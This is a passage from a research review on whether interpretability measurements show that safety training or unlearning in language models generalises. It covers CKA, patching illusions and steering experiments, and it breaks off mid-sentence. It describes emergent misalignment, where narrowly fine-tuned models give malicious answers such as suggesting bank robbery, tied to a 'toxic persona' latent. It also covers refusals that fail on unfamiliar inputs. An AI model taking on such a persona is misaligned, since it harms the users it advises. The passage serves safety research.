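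The distances distinguished the recoverable models from the unrecoverable one before any relearning. Accuracy was less reliable. When Xu and colleagues combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the model unlearned at the highest rate had 9.7 per cent accuracy on the forget set after unlearning, but only 2.2 per cent after relearning. The model unlearned at the middle rate had only 3.6 per cent accuracy after unlearning, but recovered to 81.2 per cent. So measuring a model's internals can help predict its later behaviour in ways that a behavioural score does not.

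However, the learning rate alone would have predicted the same outcomes, and the same distance can precede different amounts of recovery, depending on the relearning procedure. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the most influential weights and relearned on half of the retain set instead of the forget set. The distance after unlearning was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the table, but accuracy rose only from 37.8 to 46.9 per cent. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", since in their main experiments even a tenth of the forget set restored performance. They also limit their claim about prediction to a fixed relearning procedure.

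A large distance does not indicate success either. The model with a distance of 133 had forgotten permanently because it could no longer do anything it had been tested on.

### Comparison with a model that never learned

CKA with the original model measures how much unlearning changed the model, but not whether it made the right change. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) therefore compared unlearned image classifiers with ten models trained from scratch without the forgotten class. These models differ from one another because training involves chance. On images of the missing class, another model trained the same way had an average CKA of 0.80 with the ten, a realistic target for unlearning. The original model, which had learned the class, scored 0.58.

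The researchers also tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on five images of the forgotten class. They counted the epochs, or passes through the training images, that each model needed to recognise at least 90 per cent of new images of that class.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
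| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | Not reached (0 of 3 runs) |

All three unlearned models kept about 97 per cent accuracy on the other classes, so judging by their outputs, they had forgotten successfully. But SSD's CKA score was hardly higher than the original model's, which suggests that its representation of the forgotten class had moved little towards that of a model that never learned it. SSD and POUR-D also relearned the class faster than the retrained models did. Most of the retrained models eventually learned the class too, so recovery alone does not prove that knowledge was hidden in the model, but unusually fast recovery gives some reason to think it was.

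But the CKA scores did not predict how fast each model would relearn the forgotten class. The POUR-D model was the most similar to the retrained models of all those tested, yet it relearned the class sooner than the SSD model. The Amnesiac model was far less similar and never relearned the class in the time allowed. Yong and colleagues therefore treat a score outside the retrained models' range as evidence of a mismatch, but they do not treat a score inside that range as proof of complete forgetting.

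An earlier study on a much larger set of images found a similar split. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, made classifiers forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. By CKA, every unlearned model was still closer to the original than to a model retrained without those classes. For many methods, changing all the layers produced much the same representations and output scores as changing only the last layer, which suggests that the unlearning had mostly changed how the model used its representations. Three other methods produced models with very little similarity to either the original or the retrained model, and the representations of these models had largely collapsed. A low CKA can therefore indicate damage as well as thorough unlearning.

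### Little measured change, and refusals that generalised

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, report a case where a small internal change accompanied safe behaviour on an unfamiliar kind of input. This suggests that a small change does not always mean the training was superficial. They studied three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Using only text, they trained each model to give a fixed refusal instead of harmful answers, while keeping its responses to ordinary questions close to the original model's. They then tested each model on 500 images that contained harmful requests.

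In LLaVA, one of the three, the share of responses without a recognised refusal phrase fell from 86 to 1 per cent. Not all of the 86 per cent were harmful, because the count included useless or incoherent replies. A separate safety classifier judged 34 per cent of responses unsafe before the training and 0.4 per cent after it. By either measure, the training had generalised from text to these images. Yet LLaVA's activations on images were very similar before and after the training, with a CKA of 0.95.

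Balaji and colleagues suggest that LLaVA applies one decision boundary to text and images near its output, and that the training moved this boundary without reorganising the representations behind it. They did not test this directly, and their CKA scores allow another explanation. CKA subtracts the average activations before comparing representations, and they computed it separately for each kind of input, such as harmful images. If the training had shifted the activations for all harmful images in the same direction, towards refusal, the subtraction would have hidden the shift. Such a shift is plausible because the model had learned the same refusal for every harmful request. Comparing the average activations before and after training would show whether it occurred.

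LLaVA's result was the exception in that study. The researchers tested three models in two directions, from text to images and from images to text. In five of these six comparisons, a lower CKA on the untrained kind of input went with stronger generalisation, as one would expect if deeper changes spread further. Six comparisons are few, and the three from text to images differed little in generalisation, since after training on text all three models responded without a refusal phrase to fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful images. Still, the pattern supports the view that CKA carries some information about generalisation.

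### Large changes with opposite outcomes

In InstructBLIP, another of the three models, behaviour and representations both changed, as developers hope. After it was trained on harmful images, the share of its responses to harmful text-only requests that lacked a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 3 per cent. Its CKA also fell further than that of the other models and began falling earlier in the network, at around layer 20. LLaVA, trained on the same images, still answered 40 per cent of the text requests without a refusal phrase, down from 74 per cent.

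InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. Balaji and colleagues think this bottleneck ties images and text closely together, so that training on one affects the other. If so, the model's design may have caused both the large internal change and the generalisation, and a similar change in a differently designed model might not have the same effect. The success also depends on the test set, since in all three models, refusals learned from text carried over less well to a more varied set of images.

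*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, the 2024 study that found separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs, also reports a large change that failed to generalise. To measure clustering, the researchers took the distance from each input's activation to the average unsafe activation and subtracted its distance to the average safe one, so a positive result means the input is closer to the safe average. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, the two kinds of input were further apart in the safety-trained versions than in the pretrained ones, especially in the later layers.

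To control exactly what the safety training covered, the researchers also trained a small model on an artificial language. Each input listed operations to perform on a string of symbols, and certain combinations of operations and strings counted as unsafe. This imitates ordinary requests, in which "design" is harmless when applied to a bicycle but not to a bomb. Safety training taught the model to respond to every unsafe input with a single "null" symbol. Again, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

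The researchers then tested the model on operations that were missing from the safety training but did the same thing as ones it had included, like a familiar request made in another language. When the model wrongly complied with unsafe inputs that used these operations, the inputs' activations lay close to the safe cluster. The separation that training had produced on familiar inputs did not extend to them.

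A plot of only the familiar inputs would have shown two well-separated clusters and given no warning of the failures. Measuring the unfamiliar inputs would have been more useful, but the study cannot show how useful, because the researchers analysed only unsafe ones on which the model had failed. Position would predict failure well if the unfamiliar inputs that the model handled correctly lay in the unsafe cluster, but poorly if they too lay near the safe cluster.

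The clusters may also partly reflect the model's uniform response to unsafe inputs. As safety training progressed, a single direction came to account for nearly 62 per cent of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12 per cent among safe ones. A model that has to produce the same symbol for many different inputs does not have to distinguish them as much, so tight clustering may show only that it has learned to produce that symbol.

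### A change that reveals the topic of training

An internal change can appear on inputs unrelated to the training data without being evidence that the trained behaviour will appear there. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as false facts about baking cakes. Others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a secret word in a guessing game or, in one case, to express a love of cats.

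The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each fine-tuned model and its original version. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's in a middle layer, then averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five token positions. The averages pointed in a consistent direction that reflected the topic of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added this average difference to the cake model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about baking.

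To check that they were not reading meaning into noise, the researchers gave the information from the offsets to an AI agent that had not been told what the models were trained on. The agent could also send each pair of models five prompts. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the offsets did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

A developer could easily mistake such an offset for evidence that safety training has generalised. Suppose a model is trained on documents about good conduct, and its activations on recipes, news reports and agent tasks then all shift in a direction associated with ethics. The shift appears far outside the training distribution, but because it is the same for every input, it does not distinguish a harmful bank transfer from an ordinary one. It may make the model more inclined to mention ethics everywhere without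 making it refuse anything in particular.

The offset did affect what the models computed. In three models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along the offset with its value from the earlier model. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting text like their training data, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted, because every training document shared a topic and a model could reduce its error by always assuming that topic.

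Mixing unrelated text into the training data supported this explanation and also showed that the trace is a poor measure of how well a model has learned its training material. One unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the unmodified model, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, adding more unrelated text kept shrinking the trace but weakened the belief much less. A developer who judged the training by the size of the trace would have underestimated how much these two models had retained.

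The offset is an equally poor indicator of how far a behaviour spreads. It was readable both in models that had learned false facts about a single subject and in models that had learned to give bad financial or medical advice and then misbehaved on other subjects. Training on varied data, as in ordinary chat tuning, produced little or no detectable offset, although it changes a model's behaviour in almost every conversation.

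CKA would miss a perfectly constant offset between two models, but a PCA plot of both together could show it as the first component. Two researchers could therefore make correct calculations on the same pair of models, with one reporting no change and the other a large one.

### What follows for the change and use premises

If a model starts responding differently to the same input, something in its computation must have changed, but the change may not appear in a particular score or at a particular layer. For example, LLaVA learned to refuse harmful images even though its CKA, which measures similarity between representations, was 0.95. Similarly, refusal training may only connect an existing representation of harm to refusal. Someone who looked for a new representation would then wrongly conclude that the training had been superficial.

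A measured change in representations also doesn't show that the model behaves differently, even on the inputs used to measure it. Yong and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give identical outputs on every example in a dataset while representing the examples differently. One can construct such a pair by multiplying one coordinate of every activation by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten. The output stays the same for every input, but CKA may fall considerably. The change premise would then be true of the measurement but irrelevant to behaviour. Evidence for the use premise has to come from elsewhere, such as an intervention on the activations.

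A measured change is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for safe behaviour that generalises, but it can still be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the change occurs when the behaviour holds than when it fails. In the Yi-6B experiments with gradient ascent, a small PCA distance was a good sign that forgetting would not last if relearning used the forget set. CKA was a weaker guide to generalisation in the vision-language models. A constant offset on unrelated text gives strong evidence about the topic of training, but almost no evidence about whether the model will refuse a harmful bank transfer.

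## Whether the model uses what was found

Researchers test the use premise with causal interventions, and what they can conclude depends on the kind of change they make.

### Ablation, steering and patching

If x is the activation at one layer and token, and v is a direction of length 1, then the component of x along v is the number v·x. Ablation sets this component to zero by replacing x with x − (v·x)v. Some researchers set it to its average over many inputs instead, because zero may be an unusual value.

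Steering replaces the activation x with x + αv. The researcher chooses the strength α and usually applies it at every token, whatever the model computed there. A negative α pushes the activation the other way and, unlike ablation, can drive the reading far below any value the model would normally produce.

Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores an activation from this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and substitutes the stored activation. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation carries information that the model uses to recall the city.

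An interchange intervention is a patch that swaps only some directions and leaves the others alone. Call the run that receives the patch the base and the run that supplies it the source. Then

x_new = (I − QᵀQ) x_base + QᵀQ x_source,

where I is the identity matrix and the rows of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The first term keeps whatever lies outside the chosen subspace in the base run, and the second brings in whatever lies inside it from the source run. For a single direction v, this becomes x_new = x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base)v.

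A toy network from Makelov and colleagues takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Suppose x is how harmful a request is and the output is how strongly the network refuses. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Intervention on the base run | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Ablate h₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
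| Ablate h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Steer h₂ by +2 | (1, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Patch h₃ from the source run | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Changing the number h₂ has a strong effect, but h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs, so ablating it changes nothing.

### Searching for the subspace

Nobody knows Q in advance in a real model, so distributed alignment search, which Huang and colleagues use, learns it from pairs of inputs. The researcher first proposes a simple account of the model, for example that it judges whether a request is harmful and refuses if so, and uses this account to predict the result of a swap. If the base is a request for a cake recipe, the source is a request for a bomb recipe, and the swapped subspace holds the judgement of harm, the model should refuse to give the cake recipe.

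The search starts from some Q, performs the swap on many pairs and compares the outputs with the predictions. It then adjusts Q to make the predicted outputs more probable, by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the patched model assigns to the predicted output. The model's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the patched model produces the predicted output. In the toy network, swapping h₃ gives the right output for every pair, so the accuracy is 100 per cent.

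### Control, dependence and mediation

Causal experiments can support three different claims about a direction:

- **Control:** pushing activations along the direction changes the behaviour.
- **Dependence:** the behaviour disappears if researchers remove the direction.
- **Mediation:** training changed the behaviour by changing the model's readings along the direction.

The use premise requires dependence. An explanation of how a safety intervention works by changing a representation requires mediation.

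Being able to control refusal by changing a hidden unit does not show that the unit mediates the effect of safety training. Suppose that the toy network's output was only 2h₂ before safety training, and that training added h₃ to the sum. Since h₂ is zero on every ordinary input both before and after training, the original network never refused any of these inputs, and training cannot have worked by changing h₂. Yet raising h₂ by 2 makes the original network refuse with strength 4, and lowering it by 2 in the trained network reduces refusal by 4.

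Dependence does not imply mediation either. Ablating h₃ eliminates refusal in the trained network, but training changed only how the output uses h₃, not its values.

Researchers could test mediation directly by running each prompt through both models, setting the trained model's reading to the original model's value, and measuring how much of the new behaviour disappears. Minder and colleagues did something similar with the offsets left by narrow fine-tuning, but they measured how well the models predicted text. Researchers can also stop the model from using the direction during training and see whether the behaviour still develops.

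### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

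*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ideas to make money quickly. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned.

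To find out what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, the d's are the directions and nearly all of the a's are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and its a is how active it is. Wang and colleagues' dictionary had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active at each token. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it read ordinary text, because they suspected that the concepts behind the effect had formed before any fine-tuning. They then compared the models in four steps:

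1. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000.
3. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they found the greatest strength at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and examined the texts that activated them most.

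The strongest was latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activated on attempts to make the model play a character without rules. Several of the other latents were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering the original GPT-4o towards latent 10 made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from that latent made them behave better. Steering away almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The article calls steering a "blunt instrument" because answers sometimes became incoherent or stopped abruptly at the strengths needed to cause misalignment.

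These results show that latent 10 controls the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues also asked why narrow training would activate it. They steered the original model towards the latent and measured the model's error in predicting the training answers. The error fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the latent would therefore help the model fit the wrong advice, because an assistant playing a bad character is more likely to give bad advice about cars. The same character also recommends crimes, so the misbehaviour spreads to subjects that were not in the training data.

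This is the best-developed case of an internal mechanism explaining broad generalisation, although the behaviour that generalised was bad. It is much stronger evidence than a changed plot or a good probe because it includes an intervention and a reason why training would favour the change. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent and lowered it in misaligned models almost to their original rates.

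The evidence for mediation is less complete. Wang and colleagues steered misaligned models away from latent 10 as strongly as they could without making too many answers incoherent, rather than returning the latent to its original value. Steering this strong might suppress misbehaviour that had another cause. Also, no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour. For example, latent 10 produced illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas a sarcasm latent did.

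The latent's activity also did not always match the models' behaviour. It perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in the main experiments, but it was barely active in some models that gave misaligned and often incoherent answers after training on text written by people. Wang and colleagues think those answers had a different cause. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the latent was already more active but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose with more bad data, so they see the latent's earlier activity as a possible early warning. But this means an active latent is not enough to produce the measured behaviour.

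### Blocking the persona during training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) came closer to testing mediation. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the resulting activations defined a small subspace. Nadaf fixed this subspace before fine-tuning any model on bad advice, so the misaligned models could not have influenced it.

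| Intervention | Misaligned answers with the persona subspace | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Remove it throughout training on bad advice | 0.0%, down from 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove it after that training | 36% fewer | About the same as before |

The first row is evidence that the subspace controls the model's behaviour. The middle row seems to show that misalignment cannot develop without the subspace. The last row shows either that the trained model depends on the subspace for only about a third of its misbehaviour, or that removing the subspace in this way leaves part of the mechanism intact.

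But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. A model that had not learned to give bad advice would have nothing to generalise, whatever role the persona played. Nadaf acknowledges this problem. The result would be more convincing if the model still gave bad advice in the trained field but behaved well elsewhere.

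*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival to the persona account, in which harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct and stable. It proposes combining harmful training with an objective that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in different personas. If the assistant still became malicious, the shift towards a bad character would not require that damage. Steering with latent 10 cannot decide between the two accounts, because pushing an intact model towards a bad character might cause misbehaviour even if fine-tuning causes it by blurring personas together.

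### Training on threatening images

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied much the same method to a safety intervention. They generated 700 images of threatening scenes with AI themes, wrote neutral questions and answers about them, and fine-tuned vision-language models on the images and text. The training data contained no refusals or safety labels, but the average attack success rate across three benchmarks fell from 42 to 16 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers suggest that exposure to threats gave the models a vigilant persona.

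They passed this model's activations before and after training through a sparse autoencoder and steered with the 1,000 latents that had increased most. Eight reduced attack success when added to the original model and increased it when "removed" (the paper's word) from the trained one. The strongest, latent 12, changed attack success by −18 per cent when added and +14 per cent when removed, and its most closely associated words included "warning", "caution" and "refuse". They conclude that such "bidirectional control proves genuine encoding of safety behavior".

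The experiment establishes control, but pushing in the second direction adds little evidence beyond the first. A small push changes a model's output by approximately α(g·v), where g describes how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. Changing the sign of α therefore reverses the effect. Yang and colleagues used two different models, but one was a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other, so g was probably similar in both. In the toy network, h₂ passes the same test in both directions, although neither version of the network uses it.

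The "removal" was also negative steering rather than ablation, so its effect doesn't show that the model had been relying on the latent to refuse. Subtracting a direction associated with refusal might make any model more compliant, including one that had never seen the images. Yang and colleagues could have checked this by subtracting latent 12 from the original model. If attack success rose by 14 per cent there too, the effect would not be evidence about the new training.

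The latent's activity may have increased simply because the trained model refused more often. Yang and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of each model's response, so more refusals would have raised the average activity of latents associated with refusal, whatever caused the refusals.

They also chose the eight latents for the same two effects that they then reported as confirmation. If a latent had needed only the right sign in each direction, between a quarter and a half of 1,000 irrelevant latents would have passed by chance, because a latent with the right sign in one direction tends to have it in the other. Only eight passed, so the requirement was evidently stricter, but the paper gives no threshold and no results on fresh prompts. The effects of −18 and +14 per cent may well be real, but choosing the largest of so many tends to exaggerate them. Steering with random directions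 at the same strength would have shown how large an effect to expect whatever the direction.

Finally, the study does not compare threatening images with harmless ones. In a separate test, training on images in any of twelve visual styles reduced the success rate of one attack from 35.6 per cent to between 11.2 and 13.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the content of the images rather than their style. But all twelve sets showed threatening scenes, so any short training on images and neutral descriptions might have had the same effect.

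### When a patch creates a new pathway

Patching avoids some of these problems because it uses values from a real run, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can still mislead. In the toy network, the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero in normal runs, so neither carries the signal. But patching along v from the source run changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃.

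This happens because h₁ differs between the two runs, so the component along v differs too, and the patch spreads that difference over both h₁ and h₂. Changing h₂ activates a pathway that was dormant in both runs. Ablation can fail in the same way. Removing v from the base run gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, the same output as ablating h₃.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gives something to. The correct completion is the name that has appeared only once, here Mary. The researchers looked for directions that encode the order of the names, both in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then isolated the part of each direction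 that later computation can use directly.

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| A learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
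| Only the readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the unimportant layer, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer, and removing the part of the direction that no later computation uses eliminated most of that effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion. In the residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect when reduced to the part that later computation uses, and further experiments supported its role in the task.

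The developers of distributed alignment search disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the same test to h₃ in the toy network, which both sides regard as a correct answer. A patch from 5 into 1 using only the readable part of h₃ raises the output to just 1.8, so the test would reject h₃ too. They also regard an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since their own searches have reached about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such weak effects matter, because several components often contribute to one answer and three like this one would be enough to change it.

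Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain that patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it when the other parts together push the output the opposite way. To a first approximation, the effects of patching directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the toy network, patching v raises the output by 4, patching (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4, which adds up to the increase of 4 from patching everything.

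A search that maximises the effect will tend to find such parts. In a test with film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a direction that moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the search to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept, and a study that reports a learned direction should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. A flexible search may also learn part of the task, which is one reason to repeat the search on a network with random weights.

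Two different explanations can both get a perfect score. In the toy network, swapping along v always gives the same output as swapping along h₃, and Wu and colleagues observe that the network can be seen as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden numbers would exchange the roles of the two directions, so calling one of them real is a matter of convention in this network. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components. For safety research, the choice between the explanations matters if they predict different behaviour on new inputs.

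### When an ablation appears to do nothing

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that removing one component of a language model can activate later components that normally contribute little. These backups partly replace what was lost, so the output changes less than expected. Nadaf eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment by removing the persona subspace after training. Backups may explain this small effect, or the misbehaviour may already have depended on other parts of the model as well.

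Suppose a developer ablates the harm direction in a chat model and the model still refuses harmful requests. The model may not use the direction to refuse, or a backup mechanism that responds to the typical phrasing of harmful chat messages may have taken over. If a backup took over, the same ablation could stop the model from refusing in agent tasks, where that phrasing is absent. The developer could test this by ablating both the direction and the suspected backup in chat, then ablating only the direction on agent inputs.

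## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from internals

A mechanism that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may govern behaviour on unfamiliar ones, so experiments confined to the training distribution cannot settle whether their findings hold on new inputs. A more direct test is to predict from a model's internals what it will do on a new kind of input, then run the model on such inputs and count the correct predictions. Few researchers have done this, and they have mostly used small models and tasks much simpler than refusing harmful requests.

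### Two rules that agree on the training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, while the test strings satisfied only the counting rule.

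| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | True | True | Training |
| `(())))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(()` | True | False | Test |

Refusal training poses a similar problem in the running example, because a rule based on harm and a rule based on typical phrasing may produce different behaviour only in agent work.

All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings like those in training, but their labels for the test strings varied. Sixty-six labelled every test string true, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90 per cent of them false, in line with the nesting rule, and many fell in between. The models differed in number of layers, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

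Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule using only training-type strings. They examined the models' attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. These models produce their label at the final token, so the researchers measured each head's attention from that token to each bracket. A violation is a position at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In the test string above, the third bracket is the only violation. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both.

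They predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on the test strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no detectable hierarchical head, so the prediction missed them.

On models held out from fitting, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted nesting with an AUC of 0.85, but a classifier that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay, which are much easier to obtain, reached 0.95. When Li and colleagues tested on a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the fitting data, this classifier fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the head still predicted nesting with an AUC of 0.73. Frontier developers usually face this kind of unfamiliar combination, because each new model has a somewhat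 new training recipe. An AUC of 0.73 would be useful to them, though far too low to rely on alone.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether the models needed these attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens and measured how the labels changed. The effect depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads, which were much more common, attend to violations only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets, and to the other positions otherwise.

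After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, while models with sign-matching heads followed it more. The sign-matching heads therefore interfered with following the rule, even though their presence was good evidence that a model followed it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a by-product of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

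This contrast appeared only when the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they used behaviour on training-type strings instead, ablating either type of head tended to reduce nesting. One reason may be that some heads change roles. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-type strings switched to attending consistently to violations on the test strings, so a description based on the training-type strings would have been wrong for those heads.

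The ablation lowered accuracy on training-type strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it substantially changed how the models labelled test strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs and become unreliable on other inputs.

### A shortcut that training had hidden

Eighteen models followed neither rule on the test strings. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. On training-type strings, this shortcut would correctly label every true string but only half of the false ones, or about 75 per cent overall. The models scored at least 99 per cent on those strings, so they cannot have been using the shortcut there.

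Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early training. A model may first learn to check the opening bracket, because that is easy and often works. It may later learn a better method that overrides the shortcut on familiar strings without erasing it, so the shortcut can still take over on unfamiliar ones. All eighteen models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. This fits the account, because weight decay tends to remove unneeded circuits. Many other one-layer models also seemed to use the shortcut before they settled on the counting rule. The researchers did not locate the leftover circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

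This may be the study's most worrying result for safety training. Behavioural tests on familiar inputs would not have revealed the shortcut. Searching the model's internals for the two expected rules would probably have missed it too, because researchers tend to look for mechanisms they have already thought of. A chat model might similarly first learn to refuse messages that begin with certain phrases, later learn a better criterion, and then go back to relying on the phrases when given a page of tool descriptions.

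### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. The models learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, a model could do this correctly by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause, because these were the same word in the training sentences.

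The first auxiliary and the main auxiliary are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The researchers looked in the first three layers for heads with substantial attention to the main auxiliary in the types of sentence used in training. They predicted that models with such a head would correctly move the main auxiliary in new sentences like this one.

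The AUC was 0.76. Of the 59 models that had such a head, 76 per cent mostly used the main-clause rule. The reported figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models did, so models with the head were only modestly more likely to use it than models overall. This may be partly because, in every training sentence, a head that attended to the first auxiliary would attend to the same word as one that attended to the main-clause auxiliary. It would therefore meet the researchers' criterion just as well.

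Ablating these heads changed the models' choices on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads had some predictive value, although the models did not appear to depend on them.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang and colleagues predicted whether a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a given unfamiliar prompt correctly. They started from mechanisms that researchers had already found on familiar prompts by using interchange interventions, which swap part of an activation between two runs. For example, when the model is asked which country a city is in, it appears to read the city, store the country in a particular subspace of its activations, and then output the country.

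Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether this mechanism produced the answer to a new prompt:

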